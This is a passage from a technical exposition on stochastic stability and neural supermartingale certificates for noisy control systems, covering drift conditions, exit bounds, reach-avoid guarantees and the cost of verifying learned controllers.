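Complete checking is impossible when the controller is a black box, when nobody can bound the error in the dynamics, or when the state has too many dimensions for the verifier to finish. The almost Lyapunov theorem seldom helps in these cases, because its conditions are also hard to check.

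Accepting a positive error c can make a check feasible where the strict condition takes too much computation, because the verifier no longer has to resolve margins that shrink to zero. If V̇ + aV has Lipschitz constant α + aM₁ and is at most zero at the centre of a box, it is at most c throughout the box as long as the corners are within c/(α + aM₁) of the centre. Allowing this error raises the ultimate bound. Dimension still limits the method, because halving c in six dimensions can require 64 times as many boxes.

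## Stability in probability for noisy systems

An ultimate bound requires a limit on the error at every moment, but Gaussian noise has no such limit because a disturbance of any size can occur. The proof then has to rely on V decreasing in expectation. Noise also provides another reason why a small bad set can be harmless, since it spreads the state out and the state seldom lands in the set.

### What stability means when the state is random

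In discrete time, the next state is xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, wₖ), where the noise terms wₖ are independent draws from one distribution. The origin is stable in probability if, for every ε > 0, the probability that the state ever moves more than ε from the origin goes to zero as the starting state approaches the origin. The state converges almost surely if it tends to the origin with probability 1. It is mean-square bounded if the expected value of |xₖ|² stays below some fixed number.

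A system can have some of these properties without the others. In the first two rows below, each factor has probability one half, and in the last row w is Gaussian with mean zero.

| Next state | Stable in probability | Converges almost surely | Expected x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x or 0.2x | Yes | Yes | Tends to zero |
| 2x or 0.2x | Yes | Yes | Grows without limit |
| x/2 + w | No | No | Stays bounded |

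In the second system, ln|x| falls by 0.46 per step on average, so the state converges with probability 1. But the expected value of x² doubles at each step, because rare runs in which the state doubles many times dominate the average. In the third system, the noise keeps moving the state even at the target.

Kushner (1974), in *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, points out that a state can converge only if the random effects die out near the target, and he does not expect this to be common. His own example is a case where they do. A controller measures x only at random times and holds its input in between, so ẋ = −ax − Kx(tₙ) until the next measurement. A wait of length Δ multiplies x by

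(1 + K/a)e^(−aΔ) − K/a.

With a = 1 and K = 2, a wait of 0.2 multiplies x by 0.46 and a wait of 1.5 multiplies it by −1.33. x would diverge if every wait were 1.5. If both waits are equally likely, the expected value of x² falls by about 1 per cent per measurement, and x converges almost surely.

When the noise persists at the target, only weaker guarantees are possible. *White noise perturbation of locally stable dynamical systems* (Sultanov, 2015) distinguishes strong stability, where one probability bound covers the whole path, from weak stability, where the bound applies to each moment separately. For example, a system whose next state is x/2 + w, where w is weak noise, is very likely to be near the origin at any given time, but almost every run eventually strays far away.

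### The drift condition and the maximal inequality

The drift of V at a state x is the expected change in V over the next step. Kushner's basic condition is

E[V(xₖ₊₁) | xₖ = x] − V(x) ≤ −q(x), with q(x) ≥ 0.

V must be non-negative. V(xₖ) is then a non-negative supermartingale, so it converges almost surely. Since V cannot fall below zero, the expected total of the decreases q(xₖ) is at most V(x₀), so q(xₖ) tends to zero. If q is continuous and zero only at the target, and V grows without bound far from the target, the state converges to the target almost surely.

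If q = aV, the expected value of V shrinks by a factor of 1 − a per step, and V almost surely tends to zero exponentially fast. The online notes *Stochastic stability* (2023) also give a version that requires the expected decrease only after a fixed number of steps, as long as the one-step drift is never positive.

The drift condition also limits how far a run can stray on its way to the target:

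P(sup V(xₖ) ≥ λ) ≤ V(x₀)/λ.

This bound follows from stopping each run as soon as V reaches λ. The stopped V is still a supermartingale, so its expected value after N steps is at most V(x₀). It is at least λ on the runs that have reached λ and non-negative on the rest, so the probability of reaching λ within N steps is at most V(x₀)/λ, for every N. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) attributes the inequality to Ville, while *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* states the continuous-time form as Doob's. If λ is the smallest value of V at distances of ε or more from the origin, V(x₀)/λ also bounds the probability of ever getting that far. When V is continuous, this bound goes to zero as x₀ approaches the origin, which gives stability in probability.

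Kushner notes that the inequality cannot be improved without further information. If V doubles or drops to zero with equal probability, the chance of reaching twice its starting value is exactly one half, which equals the bound. For a particular system, however, a different V may give a better bound. If the first system in the table starts at |x| = 1, V = x² bounds the chance that |x| ever reaches 2 by 1/4, and V = |x|³ bounds it by 1/8. The true chance is about 0.063, almost all of it from runs in which |x| rises on each of the first four steps. V = x⁴ fails the drift condition because its expected value rises by 4 per cent per step.

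The derivation still works if the condition holds only where V < λ, because it stops each run when V reaches λ. With probability at least 1 − V(x₀)/λ, the state never leaves this sublevel set, and on those runs V and q behave as before. But V has to be non-negative everywhere, and the expected value must include states outside the sublevel set, since a noisy step can land there.

### The generator in continuous time

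A stochastic differential equation has the form

dx = f(x)dt + g(x)dB,

where B is Brownian motion, the continuous-time counterpart of independent Gaussian steps, and g sets the strength and direction of the noise. The drift of V is now a rate, LV, and the operator L is the generator of the process. Khasminskii (2012), in *Stochastic Stability of Differential Equations*, uses it in place of the derivative along the path, and traces this stability theory to a 1960 paper by Kac and Krasovskii. By Itô's formula,

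LV = ∇V·f + ½ tr(gᵀ∇²V g),

where ∇²V is the matrix of second derivatives and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries.

The second term arises because Brownian motion moves the state by a distance of order √h in a short time h. The first-order effect of this movement on V averages to zero. The second-order effect depends on the square of the distance, so it is of order h, like the effect of f. V therefore needs second derivatives, which a ReLU network does not have. In discrete time, no derivatives are needed.

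For dx = −x dt + σ dB and V = x², the formula gives LV = −2V + σ², so V rises in expectation near the origin, however small σ is. If LV ≤ 0 everywhere, the maximal inequality holds as in discrete time.

Noise that vanishes at the target can even stabilise an unstable system. In *Neural Stochastic Control*, Zhang, Zhu and Lin train controllers on this principle, using a theorem of Mao. Suppose that V is at least a positive multiple of some power of |x|, and that

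LV ≤ c₂V and |∇V·g|² ≥ c₃V².

The state then converges exponentially fast almost surely if c₃ > 2c₂, even if c₂ is positive. For example, without noise, solutions of ẋ = x grow as e^t. With noise, take dx = x dt + 2x dB and V = x². Then LV = 6V and |∇V·g|² = 16V², so c₂ = 6, c₃ = 16 and the condition holds. Almost every path shrinks as e^(−t), even though LV is positive. The expected value of x² still grows as e^(6t), so almost sure convergence does not keep the average error small.

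### A constant term in the drift

With persistent noise, the drift condition needs a constant, as the decrease condition did for bounded errors:

E[V(xₖ₊₁) | xₖ = x] ≤ (1 − a)V(x) + c.

Taking expected values and repeating the inequality gives

E[V(xₖ)] ≤ (1 − a)^k V(x₀) + c/a.

*Stochastic extinction* (2026) derives the continuous-time form from LV ≤ −aV + c. The ultimate bound is c/a, as before, but here it bounds the average of V over runs. At any late time, the probability that V is at least λ is therefore at most about c/(aλ).

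Suppose that w is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 in the system x/2 + w. Taking V = x² gives a = 0.75 and c = 0.01. The expected value of V then settles at or below about 0.013, which is also its exact limit. This bounds the probability that |x| ≥ 1 at a late time by about 1.3 per cent, but the true probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. The average of V is therefore a poor guide to the probability of rare events when the noise is Gaussian.

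A weaker requirement is that V falls in expectation by at least some ε per step outside a bounded set, and that its expected next value is bounded inside the set. These are called Foster–Lyapunov conditions, partly after Gordon Foster, who proved such a result in 1953 for Markov chains with countably many states. Kushner shows that the state keeps returning to the set, and that the expected return time from a state x outside it is at most V(x)/ε. In the same example, V falls by at least 0.02 in expectation when |x| ≥ 0.2, so the expected return time from |x| = 1 is at most 50 steps. Without noise, the return takes three steps. *Random-Time, State-Dependent Stochastic Drift for Markov Chains and Application to Stochastic Stabilization* (2010) requires the decrease only between random times, which suits control over a channel that sometimes loses messages.

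### Exit bounds over a finite time

Suppose that E[V(xₖ₊₁) | xₖ = x] ≤ V(x) + c. Over N steps, the quantity V(xₖ) + c(N − k) is a supermartingale. It starts at V(x₀) + cN and is never below V(xₖ), so the maximal inequality gives

P(V reaches λ within N steps) ≤ (V(x₀) + cN)/λ.

*Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) uses this bound to limit the chance of reaching an unsafe set. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) points out that an earlier form of the method assumes the state never leaves the set on which the engineer checks the condition. Gaussian noise violates this assumption on any bounded set, so the engineer has to stop the process when the state leaves the set.

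The bound ignores the contraction of V. If E[V(xₖ₊₁) | xₖ = x] ≤ (1 − a)V(x) + c and λ ≥ c/a, a sharper bound is

1 − (1 − V(x₀)/λ)(1 − c/λ)^N.

For x/2 + w started at the origin, the probability that |x| reaches 1 within 100 steps is then at most 0.63, whereas the simpler bound gives 1. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) also uses the contraction, and includes a factor in the supermartingale that can be tuned to tighten the bound. For continuous time, *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) lets both the growth rate and the constant vary with time.

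Sultanov gets far better bounds for weak noise by using higher powers of V. Take dx = −x dt + μ dB with V = x², and let

V₁ = V + μ²(T − t),

V₂ = V² + 3μ²V₁,

V₃ = V³ + (15/4)μ²V₂.

Up to time T, the drift of each is at most zero, because the added terms cancel the positive part of its drift. The table gives the resulting bound on the probability that |x| reaches 1 by time T when x starts at the origin and μ = 0.1.

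| Function | Bound | Bound for T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| V₁ | 0.01T | No information |
| V₂ | 0.0003T | 0.3 |
| V₃ | 0.000011T | 0.011 |

Sultanov repeats the construction to prove that, for any whole number N, the state probably stays near the target for a time of almost μ^(−2N) if it starts close enough and μ is small enough. The proof requires only that the noiseless system has a Lyapunov function near the target and that the noise has bounded strength.

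### Why the state cannot stay for ever

All these exit bounds eventually reach or approach 1, and no better proof could prevent this. Suppose that xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ) + wₖ, where f is bounded on a bounded region D and wₖ is Gaussian. A large enough wₖ takes the state out of D, and from any state in D this happens in one step with probability at least some p > 0. The probability of staying in D for N steps is therefore at most (1 − p)^N, which goes to zero as N grows.

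The exit may still come too late to matter. For x/2 + w and the region |x| ≤ 1, the chance of leaving in one step is smallest at x = 0. If w has standard deviation 0.5, that chance is 4.6 per cent, so the average exit time is at most 22 steps. With standard deviation 0.1, the same argument only bounds the average by about 7 × 10²² steps.

In continuous time, *Almost sure stability of controlled degenerate diffusions* studies a property close to ordinary stability, in which the state stays near the target with probability 1. Noise that acts in every direction rules this out. *Generalized Invariance Principles for Stochastic Dynamical Systems and Their Applications* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which the state almost surely never crosses a level set of V. On that level set, LV must not be positive and the noise may act only along the surface. As the state approaches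 the level set, the noise across the surface must shrink at least in proportion to the remaining gap in V. Sensor noise or wind would rarely satisfy these conditions on the noise.

### When the drift condition fails on a small set

In a noisy system, the bad set Ω consists of the states where the drift condition fails. The tube argument of Liu and colleagues cannot limit the time spent in Ω, because a discrete-time state jumps and a Brownian path has no velocity at any moment, so it has no curvature to bound. A Brownian path can also double back any number of times in a short interval.

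Nobody seems to have published a noisy counterpart of the almost Lyapunov theorem. The closest result, by Zhou and colleagues, allows LV to be positive on a bounded set of any size. For a positive r, let v be the highest value of V among the states where LV > −r. They prove that if V(x₀) > v, the expected time for V to fall to v is at most (V(x₀) − v)/r. Like the bounded-error argument for the spiral, this guarantees at best that V falls to its highest value on the set where LV is positive, however small that set is.

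Zhou and colleagues also show that a bounded path spends at least a fraction r/(r + B) of its time in states where LV > −r, where B is the maximum of LV. V cannot fall at rate r forever, so the path must keep returning to states where V falls more slowly or rises. But proving stability despite a small bad set requires an upper limit on the time spent in that set, not a lower one.

Additive noise provides such a limit. The argument that follows is not a published theorem, though each step is elementary. Let xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ) + wₖ, where the probability density of w is at most C everywhere, and suppose that at every state

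E[V(xₖ₊₁) | xₖ = x] ≤ (1 − a)V(x) + c + K·1_Ω(x).

Here 1_Ω(x) is 1 in the bad set and 0 elsewhere, so K limits how badly the condition fails. Wherever the state is now, its next position has a density of at most C. The chance of landing in Ω is the integral of that density over Ω, which is at most C·vol(Ω). Taking expected values, we get, for every k ≥ 1,

E[V(xₖ₊₁)] ≤ (1 − a)E[V(xₖ)] + c + K·C·vol(Ω).

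The bad set therefore acts like an addition to the constant c, and the long-run expected value of V is at most

(c + K·C·vol(Ω))/a.

Starting inside Ω adds at most K to the expected value after the first step, and this contribution is then multiplied by 1 − a at each later step.

For a planar example, let V = |x|², let w have standard deviation σ in each direction, and suppose |f(x)|² ≤ V/2 outside Ω. Then a = 0.5, c = 2σ² and C = 1/(2πσ²). Let Ω be a disc of radius 0.01, whose area is 3.14 × 10⁻⁴, and let K = 1.

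| σ | C | Long-run bound without the bad set | Added by the bad set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1,592 | 0.0004 | 1 |

Reducing the noise tenfold makes the bad set's contribution to the bound a hundred times larger, because weak noise concentrates the next state in a small area, which f may center on Ω. The total bound is smallest, at 0.04, when σ is about 0.07. Once C·vol(Ω) exceeds 1, it is no longer a useful bound on a probability. Replacing it with 1 gives (c + K)/a, as if the state were always in Ω.

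A hidden equilibrium shows why a bound based on volume must get worse as the noise weakens. In this example, the disc is centred on a state p at distance 1.4 from the origin, with f(x) = p throughout the disc and f(x) = 0.7x elsewhere. K = 1 is then just large enough. Without noise, a state in the disc moves to p and stays there, with V = 1.96, close to the limit of K/a = 2. With σ = 0.1, the next step leaves the disc 99.5 per cent of the time. With σ = 0.01, this falls to 61 per cent, and with σ = 0.002 the state stays in the disc for about 270,000 steps on average. The noise thus serves the same purpose as the non-vanishing condition in the deterministic theorem, but sufficiently weak noise moves the state out of the disc too slowly to help.

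The bound can also be very loose, because the proof uses only the size of Ω and not where f sends the state. In this example, a state that leaves the disc moves towards the origin and, when σ = 0.01, hardly ever returns to the disc.

Unlike the deterministic theorem, this bound depends on the total volume of the bad set, which random sampling estimates. It also permits much larger bad sets in high dimensions. In six dimensions with σ = 0.1, a = 0.5 and K = 1, a bad set of volume 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ adds 0.01 to the bound. On the six-dimensional band used earlier, about 17 million clean samples would show with 99 per cent confidence that the bad set is no larger than this, compared with 240 trillion for the deterministic threshold. However, each sample takes more work to check because it requires computing an expected value over the noise.

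### Conditions on the noise and the region

The long-run bound requires the drift condition at every state outside Ω. Samples or a verifier usually cover only a bounded region, and Gaussian noise eventually takes the state out of it. If we add noise of any strength to the earlier system ẋ = −x + x³, the state eventually passes |x| = 1 and escapes to infinity, even though V = x² decreases near the origin in the noiseless system. Sultanov notes that if the noiseless system has a second stable equilibrium, the origin is not even weakly stable under persistent noise.

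An engineer who can't establish the condition globally can combine the small-set argument with the exit bound. Suppose that the drift condition holds wherever V < λ, apart from Ω, and that the start is outside Ω. Stopping each run when V reaches λ gives

P(V reaches λ within N steps) ≤ (V(x₀) + cN + K·C·vol(Ω)·(N − 1))/λ.

In the planar example with σ = 0.1, λ = 4 and V(x₀) = 0.5, the chance of exit within 20 steps is at most 0.25. Without the bad set, the bound would be 0.225. Most of the bound's growth with N comes from the constant c, so c limits the useful time horizon here, rather than the bad set.

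Finally, the noise must act on every state variable. Wind changes a drone's velocity directly but its position only through the velocity. In a discrete-time model where the next position depends only on the present position and velocity, the next state lies on a lower-dimensional surface, so its density has no finite upper limit C. The state could then land with high probability in a thin bad set along that surface, even though the set has almost no volume. The noise may reach all the variables after two or more steps. A density bound over that many steps can then replace C, but the engineer has to derive it from the dynamics.

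## Neural supermartingale certificates for learned controllers

If the drift condition holds at every state, there is no bad set to account for. One way to show this for a learned controller is to train a second neural network as V and check the condition by computer over the whole region. The checked network, called a supermartingale certificate, guarantees that, with at least a stated probability, the noisy system reaches its target without passing through unsafe states.

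### Ranking supermartingales

Computer scientists first used ranking supermartingales to prove that programs with random choices eventually stop. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, applied them to noisy systems with neural controllers. The next state is f(x, π(x), w), where π is the controller and w is the noise. A ranking supermartingale for a target set is a continuous function V that is never negative and satisfies, for some fixed ε > 0,

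E[V(xₖ₊₁) | xₖ = x] ≤ V(x) − ε

at every state x outside the target set. V cannot keep losing ε per step without becoming negative, so the state reaches the target set with probability 1, in at most V(x₀)/ε steps on average. Lechner and colleagues count this time limit as an advantage over stochastic Lyapunov functions, although Kushner's older bound on the return time has the same form.

The limit on the average time to reach the target depends heavily on the choice of V. The earlier system multiplies x by 1.2 or 0.2 with equal probability. Suppose it starts at x = 1 and the target set is |x| ≤ 0.1. With V = x², the expected decrease just outside the target is only 0.0026, so the limit is 385 steps. With V = ln(|x|/0.02), set to zero where |x| is below 0.02, the expected decrease is 0.71 at every state outside the target, so the limit is 5.5 steps, compared with a true average of about 4.

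A system that reaches the target set may later leave it, so Lechner and colleagues assume that no possible value of the noise can take the state out of the set. This assumption is realistic for bounded noise and a strongly contracting controller, but it cannot hold for any bounded target under Gaussian noise.

### Reach-avoid certificates

A ranking supermartingale says nothing about the route to the target. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, added conditions on the level of V. For some β > 1, their reach-avoid supermartingale must satisfy:

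- V ≥ 0 at every state;
- V ≤ 1 at every starting state;
- V ≥ β at every unsafe state;
- the expected next value of V is at most V(x) − ε at every state outside the target set where V(x) ≤ β.

To get from these conditions to a probability, stop each run when it reaches the target set or when V reaches β. Until then V falls by at least ε per step in expectation, so the run stops after at most V(x₀)/ε steps on average, and it stops with probability 1. (The proof in the paper's appendix omits the factor 1/ε, which does not affect the conclusion.) By the maximal inequality, V reaches β with probability at most V(x₀)/β, which is at most 1/β. In all other runs the state reaches the target set while V is still below β, so it has not visited an unsafe state. The probability of reaching the target safely is therefore at least

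1 − 1/β.

A 95 per cent guarantee needs β = 20. The same certificate gives a better guarantee for starting states with lower V, such as 99 per cent when V(x₀) = 0.2. A 100 per cent guarantee would need an infinite β, so the method cannot provide one if there are any unsafe states.

The guarantee covers the system only until its state first reaches the target set, so it does not rule out a later visit to an unsafe state.

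### Training and checking the network

Žikelić and colleagues first train the controller with PPO, using a reward of 1 in the target set and −1 in the unsafe set. They then train V and the controller together, with a loss that penalises violations of the starting, unsafe and decrease conditions at a set of training states. To estimate the expected value of V at the next state, they average V over sampled noise. This estimate is good enough for training, but using it in the final check would give only a statistical guarantee.

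The check therefore computes a strict upper bound on the expected next value. It divides the possible noise values into cells, bounds the highest V that each cell can produce, and adds up these bounds weighted by the probability of each cell. (The appendix prints the largest cell volume in place of these probabilities, which is a slip.)

Suppose the next state is 0.5x + 0.1w, where w lies between −1 and 1 and has a triangular density that peaks at zero. With V = x² and x = 0.4, the exact expected next value of V is 0.0417. Dividing the noise into four equal intervals gives weights of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 and an upper bound of 0.0525. Forty intervals lower the bound to about 0.043. Since V(x) is 0.16, even the four-interval bound proves that V falls in expectation at this state.

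To cover the states in between, the check uses a grid with a vertex within distance τ of every state, where distance is the sum of the differences in each coordinate. Let L_f, L_π and L_V be the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the controller and V. Moving from a vertex to a state within τ of it changes the next state by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, so it changes the expected next value by at most L_V L_f(1 + L_π)τ. It also changes V(x) itself by at most L_Vτ. The decrease condition therefore holds around a vertex x̃ if

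E[V(xₖ₊₁) | xₖ = x̃] < V(x̃) − Kτ, with K = L_V(L_f(1 + L_π) + 1).

Interval arithmetic bounds V directly over each grid cell to check the starting and unsafe conditions. It passes a whole box of states through the network and returns a range that contains every output for those states.

When a vertex or cell fails, the algorithm adds it to the training states and trains again, as in the deterministic learner–verifier loop, but it also refines the grid. A vertex can fail this stricter test even though V satisfies the original condition there, so a finer grid may be enough. The loss also penalises large Lipschitz constants in both networks, because a smaller K allows a coarser grid.

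The margin makes dimension the main obstacle. With L_V = 5, L_f = 1.1 and L_π = 3, K is 27. If V falls by at least 0.1 in expectation, the grid spacing can be 0.0035 in two dimensions, and a square with sides of 1.4 needs about 161,000 vertices. Even with the same spacing, a four-dimensional cube with sides of 1.4 would need about 26 billion vertices, and the program has to bound an expected value at each one.

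### Certified probabilities in discrete time

Žikelić and colleagues test the method on three tasks, each with two state variables, under a three-hour limit. Their baseline trains V only for reaching the target, then rescales it and finds the largest β that holds on the unsafe set.

| Task | V trained only to reach the target | V trained to reach and avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system with limited control | 83.4% | 93.3% |
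| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Avoiding two obstacles | Failed | 90.4% |

For the pendulum, the baseline V is less than twice as large on the unsafe set as at the start, whereas the jointly trained V is almost 13 times as large. This difference affects what can be proved with each V, and the pendulum may be much safer under the baseline than the proven 47.9 per cent.

In another experiment they cut the controller's initial training from 100 rounds to 20. When the controller was then held fixed, the search for a certificate failed on all three tasks. When the algorithm could also change the controller, it certified thresholds of 96.7 per cent on the linear system and 80.9 per cent on the obstacle task, but still failed on the pendulum. Searching for a certificate can therefore improve a poor controller, but not always enough to certify it. The 96.7 per cent is higher than the 93.3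 per cent certified for the better-trained controller, so these figures are the highest thresholds that succeeded in particular runs, not the limits of the method.

### Continuous time

A certificate for a discrete-time model does not carry over to the continuous-time system that the model approximates. For example, the expected state of dx = −½x dt + dB decays as e^(−0.5t), but in a model with steps of length 1 it halves at every step, so it decays as e^(−0.69t). The continuous path may also cross an unsafe set between two steps.

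In 2022, Zhang and colleagues trained neural controllers for stochastic differential equations using a loss that measures violations of Mao's stability condition at sampled states. In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024), Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina note that this work lacked provable guarantees, and present the first neural certificates for such systems that are checked over the whole region.

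For stochastic differential equations, the generator L replaces the expected change per step, so the decrease condition becomes LV ≤ −ζ for some ζ > 0. The program no longer has to divide up the noise, because the generator already averages over it, but it has to bound the second derivatives of V, which requires smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound on LV over each box. If the bound is not negative, the program halves the box along every axis and tries again. It often has to do this because bounds on LV are much looser than bounds on V. Each split turns one box into 4 in two dimensions and 32 in five.

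The method succeeds on two systems with two state variables. One is an inverted pendulum with a neural controller and a random force, and the other is geometric Brownian motion, in which the noise in each variable is proportional to the variable itself. For the pendulum, a check takes 15 seconds on average and training needs about 3 checks. For geometric Brownian motion, a check takes 21 seconds on average and training needs about 11. As printed, the check skips boxes on which V takes values both above and below one of its threshold levels, and a complete check would have to include them.

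Neustroev and colleagues also claim that the state stays in the target set forever with probability at least 1 − α_S/β_S if V is at least β_S on the set's boundary and LV is negative at every point in the set where V is between α_S and β_S.

These conditions do not guarantee staying in the target set if the noise persists at the target. A counterexample is dx = −x dt + 0.1 dB with V = x² and the target set |x| ≤ 1. Since LV = −2V + 0.01, the conditions hold with α_S = 0.01 and β_S = 1, which would give a 99 per cent chance of staying forever. But every run eventually leaves, because noise can push V up again each time it falls below α_S. The paper excludes this example by assuming that noise vanishes at the target, but the random force in its own pendulum example has constant strength. For such systems, the finite-time exit bound is safe to use instead. In the counterexample, it limits the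 chance of leaving within time T to 0.01 + 0.01T for a start at V = 0.01. The reach-avoid guarantee is unaffected.

### Putting the check into the loss

Both methods train on individual states and then check the region separately. *Training with Hard Constraints* instead trains directly on the bounds. It divides the region into boxes, computes the worst possible violation of each condition over each box, and adds up the positive ones to get the loss. If the loss reaches zero, every condition holds at every state and V is a valid certificate.

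The bounds are differentiable functions of the network's parameters, so gradient descent can reduce them directly. Training therefore favours networks that are easy to verify as well as correct. The paper proves that if some setting of the parameters satisfies every condition strictly, the loss for that setting reaches zero once the boxes are small enough, but it does not prove that training finds that setting.

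The algorithm limits the number of boxes by splitting only those with the worst violations and merging neighbours that satisfy the conditions comfortably. The table compares times to certify 95 per cent for a fixed controller. The last column gives the time for the paper's scenario method, described earlier, with one million sampled states.

| System | State variables | Method of Neustroev and colleagues | Training on bounds | Sampled states |
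|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 129 s | 423 s | 30 s |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | 54 s | 14 s | 92 s |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 3 | Out of memory | 11 min | 93 s |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | Not attempted | 71 min | 31 s |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | Not attempted | 32 h | 31 s |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 10 | Not attempted | Not attempted | 94 s |

Training on bounds is slower for the pendulum, though it needs less than a fifth as many boxes. Its advantage appears in three to five dimensions, but the five-dimensional system still takes 27 times as long as the four-dimensional one. These systems are also easy, because their drift is linear and the controller already pulls the state to the origin.

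The same loss can train the controller, since the controller affects only the bound on LV. The paper does this for four systems and certifies that each reaches its goal safely with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The pendulum takes about 5 minutes, and the Lorenz system, a standard three-variable chaotic system, takes 4 hours. A three-variable model of the XV-15, an experimental aircraft with tilting rotors, takes 23 hours to certify for the transition from near-hover to forward flight. Every simulated run reached its goal safely, so the true probabilities may be well above 95 per cent.

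The last two certificates, for the Lorenz system and the aircraft, may not apply to the equations as printed. In those equations, a single random source acts on all three variables, so LV contains mixed second derivatives such as ∂²V/∂x₁∂x₂. The general formula in *Training with Hard Constraints* includes these terms, but the paper's derivation for the network covers only the unmixed ones. If the program also omits the mixed terms, the two certificates apply to systems with independent noise in each variable instead.

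### Noise probability and confidence

The 95 per cent figure from training on bounds is a probability over the system's noise. The check covers every state, so if the model and the software are correct, the certificate is certainly valid and, on average, at most 5 per cent of runs fail.

Checking randomly chosen states introduces a second probability. For the ten-variable system, *Training with Hard Constraints* finds a β that corresponds to a success probability of 99.9994 per cent. It also shows, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, that the violation rate is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This confidence applies to the size of the bad set, which here is the set of states where any of the certificate's conditions fails. The success probability of 99.9994 per cent follows only if the bad set is empty, as the paper acknowledges.

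A bad set of that size could surround the goal, so that every successful run would have to cross it. The region is a cube extending 100 from the origin along each axis, and the goal is a cube extending 25. In ten dimensions, the goal fills about one millionth of the region. Given how the paper distributes its samples, the permitted bad set could be almost 200 times as large as the goal, which is enough to fill the shell between the goal and a cube extending 42.

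Uniform sampling also misses conditions that apply only on a surface. As printed, the unsafe set in this example includes the outer boundary of the region, where V ≥ β is needed so that the certificate accounts for the state leaving the region. The boundary has no volume, so uniform samples never land on it.

How the two probabilities combine depends on what the check establishes. Suppose first that it shows the whole certificate to be valid with confidence 1 − δ, for example by adding a Lipschitz margin to random samples. The guarantee then has two layers: with probability at least 1 − δ over the samples, the controller succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/β over the noise. If the noise in operation is independent of the samples, the chance of success averaged over both is at least

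(1 − δ)(1 − 1/β).

For δ = 0.01 and β = 20, this is 94 per cent. If the certificate is valid, an average of at most 50 in 1,000 runs will fail, but if it is invalid, there is no guarantee and all 1,000 could fail for the same reason. An engineer who plans to run the controller many times may therefore want a δ far smaller than 1/β, which takes few extra samples.

If the check shows only that the bad set Ω is small, the engineer also has to limit the chance of entering it. In discrete time, the density argument used earlier for the drift condition can be adapted. No published theorem seems to state the result, but the steps are short. Suppose that V is non-negative by construction, that the state cannot leave the region, and that the noise gives the next state a density of at most C. Stop each run when it reaches the target, when V reaches β or when the state enters Ω. Until then V falls by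 at least ε per step in expectation, so a run that starts outside Ω lasts at most 1/ε steps on average. Each step lands in Ω with probability at most C·vol(Ω). The probability of reaching the target safely is therefore at least

1 − 1/β − C·vol(Ω)/ε.

In one example, the region is planar with area 4, β = 20 and ε = 0.01. The noise is triangular and independent in each direction, with a maximum size of 0.25, so C = 16. The bad set must then cover less than 1.6 millionths of the region to keep the last term below 0.01. If V is fixed in advance, about 2.9 million samples, none of them in the bad set, are enough to show this with 99 per cent confidence. With the same confidence, the success probability is then at least 94 per cent from every start outside Ω. A grid would need more than 29 million vertices, with K = 27 as before. In six dimensions, with the same noise in each direction, sampling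 would need about 12 billion samples and a grid more than 10²² vertices.

This argument does not cover the stochastic differential equations in *Training with Hard Constraints*. A continuous path passes through every state along its way, so the probability of being in Ω at a given time does not bound the probability of ever entering it.

### Conditions and unknown dynamics

All these certificates assume a known model. The method of Žikelić and colleagues requires the dynamics f with a Lipschitz constant, a controller and a V with computable Lipschitz constants, and the exact distribution of the noise. The noise must be bounded or have independent components. The interval methods for continuous time require formulas for the drift and the noise strength that a program can bound over a box.

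The region must also be closed and bounded, and the discrete-time proof assumes that the state never leaves it. With Gaussian noise, a simple fix is to treat any exit as a failure and set V to β outside the region. This raises the expected next value by up to β times the chance of leaving, so the certificate can still hold only where that chance is small. In continuous time the path cannot jump over the boundary, so it is enough that V ≥ β there.

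A larger margin can account for a bounded modelling error. If the true next state is always within e of the predicted one, the expected next value of V is wrong by at most L_V e. In the earlier example with L_V = 5, an error of 0.001 raises the margin from 0.0945 to 0.0995, which is still below the decrease of 0.1. An error of 0.01 would add 0.05, so the grid would need to be about twice as fine in each direction. An error in the noise distribution has a similar effect. If the assumed distribution can be turned into the true one by moving the noise values an average distance of s, the expected next value of V changes by at most L_V L_f s.

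Data can supply e or s, usually with some confidence 1 − δ, and the two-layer guarantee then applies. However, it is difficult to bound the error at every state, not just where there are measurements. The earlier certificates based on an estimated decrease face the same difficulty. Among the sampling methods that *Training with Hard Constraints* reviews, those of Salamati and colleagues (2021) and of Anand and Zamani (2023) need a number of samples that grows exponentially with dimension. Samari and Lavaei (2025) avoid this growth, but their kind of guarantee leaves out a small region where the conditions may fail.

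An engineer who can run the real system many times may not need V. If 90 independent runs from the same starting state all reach the target safely, the probability of success from that state is at least 95 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. This test needs no model or Lipschitz constant, and it works in any dimension. However, it covers only the starting state tested or, if the starts are random, the average over them. A certificate covers every starting state in the set, and an engineer can compute it before the controller runs on a real machine.
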